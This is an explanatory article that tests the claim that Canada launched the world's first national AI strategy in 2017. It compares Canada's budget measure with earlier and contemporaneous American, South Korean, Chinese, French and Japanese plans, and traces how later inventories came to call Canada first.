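# Did Canada launch the world's first national AI strategy in 2017?

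## What Canada announced in March 2017

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a federal programme that funds research and training in artificial intelligence (AI) at Canadian universities and institutes. Canada's government announced it in the budget of 22 March 2017. The Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* opens with the common claim that this made Canada "the first country in the world to launch" a national AI strategy. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as a strategy, since other governments had already published documents about AI, and Canada announced a sum of money with only a few paragraphs describing the plan. It also depends on whether "first" means first to publish, fund or carry out a strategy.

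### The budget passage

The Government of Canada (2017) proposed C$125 million to launch an AI strategy "for research and talent". The proposal takes up five paragraphs, fewer than 400 words, of a long budget chapter on skills and innovation. It argued that Canadian universities had become leaders in deep learning, a way of training neural networks with many layers, that their people and ideas were in demand abroad, and that the work had to stay in Canada if the country was to profit. The money would help to keep and attract leading academics and to train more postgraduates. The government also expected the strategy to connect the main centres of expertise in Montreal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton, and to attract companies looking for somewhere to invest. One sentence links the plan to a separate competition worth up to C$950 million for industrial "superclusters", in which businesses could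 propose one for AI.

The government chose CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to administer the money. CIFAR is a non-profit that brings together researchers from different universities and countries. It was a natural choice because it had run an AI programme as early as 1983, and its later programme on neural networks had Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal as co-director and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto as a distinguished fellow.

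On 22 March 2017, Canada had a budget proposal that gave the programme a name, a sum, a purpose and an administrator. The proposal set no timetable or numerical targets, and it did not mention regulation, the government's own use of AI, or the research chairs and institutes for which the programme later became known. The releases that the finance ministry and the Edmonton institute put out over the next eight days did not refer readers to a separate strategy paper.

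Later official accounts support the view that the plan was still to come, because they describe creating it as part of CIFAR's task. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that funds the programme, recorded in its evaluation of the first phase that the government chose CIFAR in 2017 to "develop and lead" the strategy (ISED, 2022). CIFAR (2022) described its own task as to "create and implement" it. Canadian Underwriter's *Ottawa promises funding to address risk of food contaminated by listeria* (2017), a trade report from two days after the budget, offers a weaker hint by putting the word "strategy" in quotation marks. But reporters quote budget language out of habit, so the punctuation may mean nothing.

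The budget passage contains no claim to be first in the world. Neither does Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2017), the Edmonton institute's release of 23 March, in which CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein, called Canada "a pioneer in AI research" that could build on its "global leadership". Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), released on 30 March, also contains no such claim. In it, the ministry promised to make the country a "world-leading destination" for investors. The line from the budget speech that Data Science Central reproduced is similar: Canada "can be a world leader in digital innovation".

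These are boasts about research and hopes for industry, with no claim about who had a policy first. That omission doesn't settle whether Canada was first, since the government may not have looked at what others were doing, and a French plan had come out only the day before. But it does mean that the label came later. Amii made no such claim in 2017, but its *Canada builds on its AI research strength with $24M investment* referred to "the world's first national AI strategy" nine years later.

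### Goals, chairs and institutes

CIFAR supplied most of the detail that the budget lacked. By September 2018 its programme page, CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, listed four goals:

1. to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers and skilled graduates in Canada;
2. to establish connected centres of scientific excellence in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto;
3. to develop "global thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI;
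4. to support a national research community in AI.

The first two goals restate the budget, and the fourth extends it modestly. The third has no counterpart in the budget passage, which does not mention ethics or law. CIFAR had a small programme for that goal, AI & Society, which paid for working groups on policy questions. The OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025), a policy database entry supplied by Canada's contact point, lists a fifth aim, cooperation between research centres and industry.

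Even with its written goals, the strategy was about the supply of researchers and had little to do with how businesses or public services would use AI. CIFAR ran it much like a research funding programme. In February 2018, CIFAR named a scientific advisory committee with members from organisations such as Google, DeepMind, Facebook and the French national science agency (CIFAR, 2018).

Most of the money went into research chairs. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a five-year award to a professor nominated by one of the institutes and approved by CIFAR. Finance announced the chairs on 30 March 2017, eight days after the budget, and CIFAR named the first 29 holders in 2018. ISED reviewed one institute's chair spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to the pay and training of graduate students and 40% to salary supplements for the chairholders.

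The three institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR's programme page described all three as "newly established", but only Vector was new. It opened on 30 March 2017, at an event where the finance minister, Bill Morneau, appeared with Ontario's premier and Toronto's mayor. The day after the budget, Amii already had an executive director and was based at the University of Alberta, whose president said that the university's researchers had led the field "for decades". Mila grew out of a laboratory that Bengio had founded at the Université de Montréal in the 1990s. The strategy gave Amii and Mila a national role and federal money to carry it out.

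Even the Vector Institute relied on provincial and corporate money as well as federal funding. Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* reports that Ontario committed C$50 million. University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched* reports that more than 30 companies had pledged over C$80 million across ten years, and that Morneau put the federal share at C$40 million to C$50 million. By these figures, the federal government was paying for about a quarter of the institute.

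### Where the money went

On paper, the government spent the whole C$125 million in fiscal year 2016–17, which had nine days left. The table at the end of the budget chapter lists the full amount under that year and no money for any other measure in the chapter.

The money moved slowly. ISED funded CIFAR under a contribution agreement, and its evaluation shows that CIFAR took in C$87,000 of strategy money as revenue in 2017, C$5.7 million in 2018, C$22.8 million in 2019, C$21.8 million in 2020 and C$15.7 million in 2021. The total, C$66.1 million, is a little over half of the announced sum. ISED's programme page, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dates the first phase from 2017 to 2022. Canada committed the funds in March 2017, but anyone who dates a strategy by its first substantial spending would have to put Canada's in 2018 or 2019.

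ISED found that 93% of the funding had gone directly to the three institutes, while CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and the AI & Society programme. Of the total, C$86.5 million (69%) was for the chairs.

ISED also evaluated the programme's results. By 31 March 2021 there were 105 chairs, of whom the programme had recruited 55 and retained 50 who might otherwise have left. Institute members supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017–18 and 1,431 in 2020–21. The count of chairs is fairly reliable. The student figure is harder to interpret, because a professor already in Canada who joins an institute adds existing students to the total, and provincial and private money was also building up the institutes. ISED's own audit branch carried out the evaluation of this ISED-funded programme, largely using data from CIFAR and interviews with people the programme funds.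 The evaluators acknowledged that these interviewees might lean towards favourable answers.

The other assessment of the first phase is less independent. CIFAR produced it jointly with the consultancy Accenture, and the strategy's executive director is among its contributors. The *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (Chowdhury, Hakim and colleagues, 2020) lists among the strategy's key impacts a 50% rise in foreign direct investment in information and communication technologies between 2017 and 2019. That rise was worth more than C$8 billion across a whole sector, and a research programme that had so far paid out less than C$30 million could hardly account for much of it.

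### Renewal and replacement

The government renewed the programme in its 2021 budget, with up to C$443.8 million over ten years. ISED's evaluation gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | C$ million |
|---|---|
| CIFAR: AI chairs, research and training | 162.2 |
| Innovation superclusters: bringing AI to market | 125.0 |
| Amii, Mila and Vector: helping businesses develop and use AI | 60.0 |
| CIFAR: its general research programmes | 48.0 |
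| Computing capacity for AI researchers | 40.0 |
| AI standards | 8.6 |

The renewal had a larger headline figure but changed the programme's direction. The 2017 money was, by its stated purpose, entirely for research and talent. The renewal gave CIFAR's AI work C$162.2 million over ten years, about C$16 million a year, compared with a nominal C$25 million a year in the first phase. Much of the rest went to commercialisation, with a small amount for standards. The government formally launched this second phase in June 2022 (Government of Canada, 2022), and a further C$174 million followed in the autumn of 2024.

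ISED's second evaluation is less favourable than the first. In a survey for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 42% of responding chairholders said that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, though this figure should be treated with caution because they were describing their own grants. The evaluation also cites a count by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of where the top 0.5% of AI researchers work. Canada's share fell from 10% in 2019, when it ranked second to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED says that Canada kept growing but other countries grew faster. That may be right, and the fall might have been steeper without the chairs. Still, keeping top researchers in the country was the main argument for the programme in 2017, and most of this decline happened during the first phase.

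The Logic (2026) reported that by May 2026 CIFAR had allocated all C$162.2 million of its talent money, with the last C$24 million going to 42 professors at nine universities. That brought the number of chairs to 143, a figure CIFAR (2026) also gives.

Two weeks later, on 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a successor called "AI for All", which he presented as Canada's "new national AI strategy". It is meant to raise the share of businesses that use AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The full text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), is about 50 pages long and follows a public consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. Its six pillars cover privacy and online safety law, AI training for the public, adoption by small businesses, a public supercomputer, a C$500 million fund for growing technology companies, and alliances with other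 countries.

"AI for All" keeps the three institutes and the chairs from the 2017 strategy. It includes C$130 million for the institutes to turn research into companies, and the government plans to expand the chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". The starting figure is lower than CIFAR's 143, and BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* puts the increase at roughly 70 appointments. Chairs and institutes made up nearly all of the original strategy, but in "AI for All" they are parts of two of the six pillars.

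It is fairer to compare the five paragraphs of 2017 with what other governments had published by that March than with the 2026 document, which makes them look like one programme within a strategy. Governments had much less to say about AI in 2017.

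## Government AI plans from before 2017

By the time of Canada's budget, the governments of the United States, South Korea and China had all published national plans for AI. On 28 February 2017, three weeks before the budget, Gong Young-il (2017), writing for a South Korean software policy institute, compared the policies of those three countries and Japan in *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점* (roughly, "AI policy directions at home and abroad"). Gong described a competition between national strategies as well as between companies. The comparison does not include Canada, whose government had not yet announced a strategy.

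### The American research plan

The most obvious rival to Canada's claim is the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The council is the White House body through which federal agencies coordinate science policy. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, gives the release date as 12 October 2016, more than five months before Canada's budget, although the covering letter bears the date 13 October. A task force drawn from 16 departments and agencies wrote the plan in about four months. It runs to some 40 pages and has seven strategies for federally funded research:

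1. invest in AI research for the long term;
2. develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together;
3. study and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI;
4. make AI systems safe and secure;
5. build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing;
6. measure AI technologies with standards and benchmarks;
7. find out what the AI research workforce needs.

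The American plan covered much more than the passage in Canada's budget, but it was weaker on money because it added no new funding. The council estimated that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015, many times what Canada would promise per year, but agencies had decided on that spending separately from the plan. On new funding, the plan's closing recommendations say only that "funding programs may need to be established" once the agencies have agreed on how to carry out the research.

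The plan did not bind the agencies either. The National Science and Technology Council's covering letter said that they would follow their own priorities and budgets but coordinate so that their research as a whole fitted the plan. The council did not write a research agenda for any agency, and it expressly left out policy on the use of AI. Its two recommendations were that the agencies develop an implementation framework and study the workforce, on which no official data existed. No standing group coordinated AI research spending between agencies, and the council only suggested that NITRD consider forming one.

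A companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covered regulation, jobs, fairness and weapons, and called for more research funding but committed none. A few days later, the Computing Community Consortium (2016), an American group of computing researchers, noted that the report had drawn more press coverage than the plan.

The first reason to count the American plan as a national AI strategy is that its covering letter describes it as the result of a White House order for "a national strategy for research and development in artificial intelligence". The plan also dealt only with AI, came from the centre of government, and applied to the whole country. Outside government, Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) described the two reports as the White House's strategy for promoting AI research.

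The American plan's lack of money is a better reason to exclude it as a national AI strategy than its narrow focus on research, since Canada's own programme was for "research and talent". Canada's government named a sum and an organisation to spend it, while the council set priorities and hoped that agencies would follow them.

Later American usage also counts somewhat against calling the plan a national strategy. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* uses that term for the American AI Initiative, which President Trump launched by executive order on 11 February 2019. On that view, the United States had no national strategy until two years after Canada. But administrations of both parties continued to use the earlier plan. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) kept all seven of its strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with business,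 and the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) revised it again. It is harder to tell how much the plan changed what agencies funded. The progress report sorts their AI research under the plan's strategies, but the agencies had been funding AI research for decades and would have done much of it anyway.

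### South Korea's trillion won

South Korea had an AI strategy and funding for it a year before Canada did. AlphaGo, built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go by four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. Two days later, President Park Geun-hye met AI experts at what HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* called a hastily arranged meeting. Her government said it would spend ₩1 trillion (about $840 million) on AI by 2020 and support a new research centre led by business. Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, Naver, SK Telecom and KT had agreed to join the centre.

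The science ministry published an "Intelligent Information Industry Development Strategy" on 17 March, the same day as the announcement and two days after the board game match. Its officials had presumably started work before the match, so the plan was probably not just a reaction to it. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the ministry promised to fund core research projects once the companies had set up their centre.

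Most of the trillion won was not new money. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a 2016 paper on investment priorities for the field, Lee Dong-wook put that year's government budget for it at ₩135.2 billion and projected that existing programmes would total ₩744.1 billion over the five years to 2020. That left room for only about ₩260 billion in additional money. Lee worked at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates research spending, and had no obvious reason to understate the figure.

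The existing spending also only loosely fit the meaning of AI in Canada's budget. Brain science and brain engineering received ₩47.6 billion of the 2016 funding, more than a third. Machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, received ₩2.9 billion, or about 2%. Lee wrote that after the March announcement, ministries and companies competed hard for the new funds, and some presented existing projects as AI.

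At the exchange rates of the time, South Korea's ₩260 billion was worth about US$218 million, more than twice Canada's C$125 million (roughly US$94 million). The comparison is rough because the Korean figure was a forecast, and a pledge that runs to 2020 depends on later budgets. Canada's sum, by contrast, was specific, and its stated purpose was entirely AI.

South Korea acted on the pledge within months. On 10 August 2016, the new science and technology council that Park had promised in March chose AI as one of the country's strategic projects, with planned funding of ₩768 billion, which may overlap with the ₩1 trillion originally pledged. The business-led research centre opened in October 2016. All of this came before Canada's announcement, and well before CIFAR began to receive substantial amounts of the Canadian money.

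Of the 2016 plans, the March strategy therefore seems the hardest to exclude. It was a national government's published plan, it had funding, and part of it was operating before March 2017. The best argument against counting it is that it was an industrial policy for "intelligent information", a Korean official term that covers AI and the data, networks and computing it relies on. Lee's breakdown supports that argument, since so much of the budget went to other things. But the government presented the strategy to the public as a response to an AI program, and a definition of AI strategy that required all spending to go to machine learning would also exclude many later plans.

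The master plan that followed has a weaker claim. Its full title is the "Mid- to Long-Term Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society", and several ministries issued it jointly on 27 December 2016, a date that both Gong and Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, give. This was a much broader document than the March strategy. Gong's summary has twelve tasks under the headings of technology, industry and society, including:

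- data and high-speed networks;
- the use of AI in public services, medicine and manufacturing;
- changes to schooling, employment policy and the social safety net;
- law and ethics for a society in which people live alongside machines;
- protection against cyberattacks and AI malfunctions.

Gong thought the plan more systematic and specific than those of the other countries, though Gong was a South Korean analyst judging South Korea's government. The plan is closer in breadth to the strategies governments publish today than anything in Canada's 2017 budget is. DataGovHub's *Republic of Korea AI Strategy*, a reference page at George Washington University, treats it as the country's AI strategy, although the page dates the plan to 2017 and much of its summary concerns open data and cloud computing.

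AI is the reason for the master plan but only part of its content, and a reader could fairly call it a plan for the digital economy. It is also doubtful that the plan brought much new money. Global Trade Alert's *Government publishes 2016 Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society* records ₩134.8 billion for research and development, almost exactly what Lee had counted in the 2016 budget, though the two figures may cover different things.

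### China's three-year plan

China's best-known AI policy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, came out in July 2017, four months after Canada's budget, but the Chinese government had already issued an earlier AI plan. In the translation of the July plan in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the government lists a three-year "Internet Plus" AI programme among the things it has already "issued and implemented".

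China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a three-year AI programme on 23 May 2016, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016). China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) reported that the commission drew it up with the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Their goals for 2018 were for China to catch up with the rest of the world in AI technology and industry, and to create a market worth more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion).

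The full text is available in English in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, published by a research centre at Georgetown University. It sets out nine groups of projects. Two are for the foundations of the field: core technologies such as deep learning, chips and computer vision, and public platforms with training data and computing power. The other seven are for products:

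- smart homes;
- intelligent vehicles;
- drones and other unmanned systems;
- security equipment;
- mobile devices and other terminals;
- wearable devices;
- robots.

There are also measures on technical standards, patents, training and international cooperation.

The ministries listed possible sources of funding, including the central budget, construction funds, industrial upgrading funds and the national research programmes, but did not give a total or say how much would be additional. They also encouraged AI companies to raise money from investors and by issuing bonds. In this respect the plan resembles the American one. Its instructions to officials were firmer, however. The ministries told all departments and regions to divide up responsibilities, track progress and report to a joint conference of ministries.

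CSET describes the document as "one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry". That seems right, because AI is its stated subject throughout, four national bodies issued it, and it set goals with a deadline. It came out ten months before Canada's budget.

China's 2016 plan has "Internet Plus" in its title because it carried out one part of a wider policy of that name. The State Council, China's cabinet, had adopted that policy in the summer of 2015 (translated in DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan*, 2015). The policy was about bringing the internet into traditional industries, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* points out that AI was only its eleventh item. This is a reason to deny that the 2015 policy was an AI strategy, but a much weaker reason to deny that the 2016 plan was one, because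 the plan is a separate document about AI. Canada's programme was also part of a wider document, as one measure in a budget chapter on skills and innovation.

A fairer criticism of the 2016 plan is that its focus was commercial. It says much less about basic science than about consumer products, doesn't mention the social effects of AI, and looked only to 2018. The July 2017 plan was more ambitious. It was issued by the State Council rather than by ministries, and it also covered safety risks, social stability and global governance. Its targets for 2030 were a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion, as OpenGov Asia reported. Someone who thinks a national strategy must have that sort of scope can reasonably date China's to 2017, but the Canadian budget passage would fall far short of the same standard.

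### The state programmes of the 1980s

Governments were putting large sums into national AI programmes more than thirty years before 2017. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, a ten-year attempt to build parallel computers that could reason by logical inference, and spent about ¥54 billion on it. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year plan worth £350 million, of which industry was to pay £150 million. The United States responded the same year, when DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA planned to spend $600 million over the first five years, and had spent about $1 billion by the time the initiative ended in 1993. It funded chips, parallel computers and AI software, as well as military projects such as a self-driving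 vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

Alvey has the weakest claim, because AI was only one of its main fields, alongside chip design, software engineering and the ways people interact with computers. The Strategic Computing Initiative was more clearly about machine intelligence, but it was one military agency's programme and was not an attempt to set national policy. Japan's Fifth Generation project has a better claim, because a national ministry planned and paid for it and its purpose was to make machines that could reason. However, it was an engineering project to develop a particular kind of computer, and "strategy" may be too grand a word for it. Canada's 2017 programme was also limited, and if a funded national research programme is enough to count as an AI strategy, Japan had one 35 years before Canada.

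## France and Japan in the same month

The American, South Korean and Chinese plans of 2016 preceded Canada's March 2017 budget by months. The French government presented an AI strategy one day before the budget, and Japan completed its own nine days after it.

| March 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | France holds public debates across the country on its planned strategy |
| 14 | French working groups hand in their proposals |
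| 17 | French ministers invite the press to a presentation of "the French strategy in artificial intelligence" |
| 21 | The French government presents the strategy to President François Hollande |
| 22 | Canada's budget proposes C$125 million for its own strategy |
| 30 | The Vector Institute opens in Toronto; Japan's strategy is still an undated draft |
| 31 | Japan's AI council dates the final version |

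### The French plan of 21 March

France began its plan partly in response to the United States. IRSEM (2017), the French defence ministry's research institute, wrote while the work was under way that France had decided to draw up a national strategy following the White House report of October 2016. Two junior ministers, Axelle Lemaire for digital affairs and Thierry Mandon for higher education and research, launched the initiative, France IA, on 20 January 2017.

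They allowed two months for it. *La stratégie IA en France* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2017), the press dossier for the presentation, describes 17 working groups that met until 14 March and submitted about 50 proposals. The organisers also heard from start-ups and nine international companies, and more than 2,000 people came to the public debates. Parliament was working on AI separately. The Assemblée nationale registered a long report on 15 March, which was parliament's advice, not a government plan.

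The government clearly meant France IA to be a national strategy. Four days before the event, the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances called it the French AI strategy in the title of its press invitation, *Présentation de FranceIA, la stratégie française en intelligence artificielle* (2017). France Stratégie, a government policy institute that had worked on the employment questions, described its report *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017) as a contribution to the national strategy that the government presented "in its entirety" on 21 March. Hollande was more modest in his foreword to the dossier. He wrote that the strategy offered "first answers" and would be a useful tool for making policy, which suggests that much of the policy was still to be made.

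The ministry's list of decisions supports that reading. It has eleven "first actions", to begin within weeks or during 2017, of which the most substantial were:

- a steering committee of researchers, business people and civil society, to carry out the working groups' recommendations;
- a programme to identify, attract and keep the best AI researchers;
- money for research infrastructure that laboratories would share;
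- a public-private consortium to choose or create an interdisciplinary AI centre;
- a French-led bid for a European research project worth €1 billion;
- investments of more than €25 million in each of ten French start-ups within five years;
- AI strategies for five industries, including cars, health and finance, by the end of 2017.

The other proposals remained recommendations for the steering committee to study before the government took further decisions. Some were expensive. In France IA's *Rapport de synthèse France Intelligence Artificielle*, the group on basic research asked for 40 grants a year for established researchers and 30 for younger ones, over ten years. At the minimum sizes it suggested, €1 million and €500,000, the grants would have cost €550 million. The group wanted them because talented colleagues were leaving for foreign companies, which was also the main worry behind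 Canada's budget. The government's list includes the talent programme but not the grants, and gives no cost for the programme.

The list includes no money that is clearly new. The talent programme was to be funded from the third round of an existing state investment programme, and the European billion depended on winning a competition. Only the start-up goal, ten investments of €25 million, has a French sum attached. It comes to at least €250 million, almost three times the value of Canada's C$125 million at the time, but it was a target for investment in companies, while Canada's sum was a research budget. The French government expected the money to come from private investors, the public investment bank and the state programme, and did not say how much each would pay.

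In Opinions Libres' *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), published ten days after the presentation, the technology writer Olivier Ezratty praised the plan's survey of French research but thought that the plan was not really a strategy, because committees with 559 contributors had included something for everyone instead of making choices. He also complained that the actions had no one in charge, no budget and no timetable. Six of the eleven actions on the ministry's list did have deadlines, but the complaint about money is largely right. Ezratty also objected that a government at the end of its term had little chance of seeing the plan through. Lemaire had already left the government in late February, before the plan was finished.

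### The Villani report and Macron's strategy

Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in May 2017, and the new government started again. In September the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician who had become a member of parliament, to lead a mission on AI. The mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018 (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018). Villani told the Assemblée nationale that it took six months instead of the planned four, which gave the team time to work closely with the government before the government announced a strategy.

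Villani had sat on the committee that guided France IA and opened the plenary session on 21 March, but he later said the mission's purpose was to "define a national strategy" for AI. The new government would hardly have asked for that if it thought France already had one.

Macron presented the strategy on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money for the years to 2022, more than fifteen times the sum in Canada's 2017 budget. In *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès* (2019), the record of a hearing before the French parliament's technology assessment office, Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy, said about €700 million was for research, €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy, with most of the remainder for public services. By the time of the hearing, the government had chosen four interdisciplinary institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and bought a supercomputer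 for researchers. It also aimed to double AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year.

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, puts spending for 2018–2022 at €1.3 billion, drawn from a mixture of sources that the state had not tracked properly. A large programme undoubtedly took place, but there is no comparable evidence for the plan of March 2017.

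Some of the 2017 France IA plan may have survived in the 2018 strategy. Both include talent, shared computing and interdisciplinary centres, and Pailhès called France IA "a first piece of work" towards the later strategy. However, these were fairly obvious things for a research ministry to want, and Canada chose two of the three without any help from France. Even if ideas carried over, that doesn't show that the 2017 plan itself was ever put into effect.

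Whether France "launched" a strategy in March 2017 therefore depends on whether the word means only announcing a strategy or also starting to carry it out. It normally means both, and Hollande's government had less than two months left to set up a committee and find the money. Canada's budget was also only a proposal when it was announced, but the same government stayed in office and funded it. The later replacement of the French plan does not disqualify it, since it had still been published and Canada has since replaced its own plan too. On balance, of the two countries, France has the better claim to have published a strategy first, and Canada to have started a lasting programme first.

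French official texts now nearly always date the national strategy to 2018. The Ministère de l'Économie's *France 2030* (2021) opens with Macron's presentation and treats the following years as the strategy's first phase. *Osez l'IA*, a later government plan to spread AI among businesses, says the President launched the strategy in 2018. The one apparent exception is the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), in which Prime Minister François Bayrou wrote that France had joined the race "as early as 2017" with an ambitious national strategy. Another passage credits that strategy to the sitting president, Macron, so Bayrou can't have meant the plan that Hollande received. The document also dates the strategy's first phase from 2018 elsewhere.

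These texts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because governments under Macron wrote most of them and had little reason to credit Hollande. The audit court, which is independent of the government, also starts from 2018, but auditors begin where the spending does. The court adds that France was following a movement that had begun in several countries in the mid-2010s, which fits poorly with the idea that national AI strategies began in Canada in 2017. However, the court has not been entirely consistent, because its earlier report, in the summary published by SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, dates the spread of national plans from 2017.

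### Japan's strategy of 31 March

Japan's strategy came out after Canada's budget, but the government had promised it almost a year before the budget. On 12 April 2016, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said that a new Strategic Council for AI Technology would set research goals for AI and a roadmap for turning it into an industry. The deadline was the end of that fiscal year, 31 March 2017. Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the council that wrote the strategy, quoted Abe's promise in a lecture in May 2017.

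The Strategic Council for AI Technology finished its *Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy* (2017) on the last day Abe's deadline allowed. The cover is dated 31 March 2017, but the version put before a government committee on 30 March was still marked as a draft, with the month and day left blank. The date therefore reflects the deadline and has no evident connection with what Canada or France had done that month.

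The council had eleven members, including the heads of Japan's main research agencies, the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, and representatives of the country's largest business federation. Its roadmap has three phases:

1. until about 2020, businesses use AI and data within separate fields, such as a single factory or hospital;
2. from about 2020 until some time between 2025 and 2030, AI and data come into general use across those fields;
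3. after that, the fields connect with one another and form what the council called an ecosystem.

The council applied these phases to productivity, health and care, and mobility, with information security as a concern in all three. It chose these areas for their social urgency, their economic effect and what AI could contribute. Some of its aims were very ambitious, such as eliminating transport accidents caused by human error by 2030. The council acknowledged that its phases described what might be technically possible, and that laws and public acceptance could delay actual use.

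Three national research centres were to lead the work, each under a different ministry. NICT, the communications institute, would concentrate on language, translation and brain science. RIKEN, a large research institute, would develop new algorithms, especially ones that learn accurately from little data. AIST, the industrial research institute, would apply the results in areas such as robotics. The strategy also includes measures to share data, connect start-ups with large companies, and train people already in work. According to an annex, the training was needed because eleven leading universities were producing only about 860 master's and 155 doctoral students in AI a year, while one forecast put Japan's shortage of specialists in AI, big data and connected devices at almost 48,000 by 2020.

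Japan's strategy is much fuller than the five paragraphs in Canada's budget. Both governments wanted more AI researchers and relied on three centres to lead the work, but Japan's council also said which problems the research should address, who would work on them, and roughly when results might follow. Dutton (2018), in *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, noted that Canada's later programme still lacked the policies on priority industries, data and wider skills found elsewhere. Japan's strategy covers all of these to some extent, although the council left ethics, privacy law and intellectual property to other government bodies.

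By April 2017, Canada had said how much it planned to spend on its strategy. The main text of Japan's strategy gives no total budget, and many of its examples are projects that ministries and agencies were already running. But Japan had begun carrying out parts of its policy before it published the whole, since its three centres were already at work and the council had been coordinating them since 2016.

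### What nine days can show

France published first, followed by Canada and then Japan. This order is only weak evidence of who had the idea first or who influenced whom, because governments need more than a week to prepare plans like these. Before Canada's finance minister gave the budget speech, Japan had been working towards a strategy for eleven months and France for two, and both were well advanced.

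Because the gap is so small, the ranking also depends on which document one chooses. By 17 February 2017, more than a month before Canada's budget, a Japanese government committee had the council's interim roadmap, which already contained the three phases. The roadmap set out much of the council's plan, but it was unfinished and committed no money, so it would be hard to call it a launched strategy. Canada's strategy was also unfinished on 22 March, when it had a sum of money but not much of a plan.

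## How the inventories came to name Canada first

The claim that Canada was first came from people compiling lists of AI strategies. It goes back at least to 28 June 2018, when Dutton, an AI policy researcher based in Canada, published the first version of an online overview of national plans. Dutton wrote that Canada "was the first country to release a national AI strategy".

### The wording from 2018 to 2026

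Dutton's overview opens with 17 governments and regional groups that had released strategies "in the past fifteen months". Counting back from the end of June 2018, that period begins at the end of March 2017, about the time of Canada's budget. Dutton also described some earlier plans, including South Korea's ₩1 trillion announcement of March 2016 and three White House reports from the end of the Obama presidency, but treated them as background. Dutton wrote that the American reports had "laid the foundation" for a strategy, and counted as South Korea's strategy a second plan, worth ₩2.2 trillion, that came two years after the first. The entry on France starts with President Macron's plan of 2018 and the one on China with the plan of July 2017, and Dutton put Japan second.

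That December, CIFAR published a fuller inventory, *Building an AI World*, in which Dutton (2018) makes the claim in two new ways. Dutton calls Canada's strategy "the first fully-funded strategy of its kind" in the summary, and calls Canada the first country or region "to release and implement" one in the introduction. Both claims are narrower than the one made in June. An earlier plan would not disprove the first if it had no budget, as was the case with the American plan, or the second if it was never implemented.

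The second edition of *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020) dropped the first edition's careful wording. CIFAR's description of itself, at the front of the report, calls the Canadian strategy "the world's first national AI strategy". A year later, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (AI Index, 2021), part of Stanford University's annual survey of data on AI, presented the same claim as a finding. It said that Canada had "published the world's first national AI strategy" and that more than 30 countries and regions had followed with "similar documents". This version is the hardest to defend, because France had presented its plan a day before Canada's budget, and what Canada published was five paragraphs long.

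CIFAR runs the programme it was describing, so it had an interest in the result, and it also decided which other plans counted. That doesn't make its inventories wrong, and both editions are open about their methods. The AI Index should be more independent because it drew on government websites, an OECD database and news coverage. But for Canada, it named CIFAR as the responsible organisation and linked to CIFAR's programme page and impact report. It may also have taken the claim from those sources.

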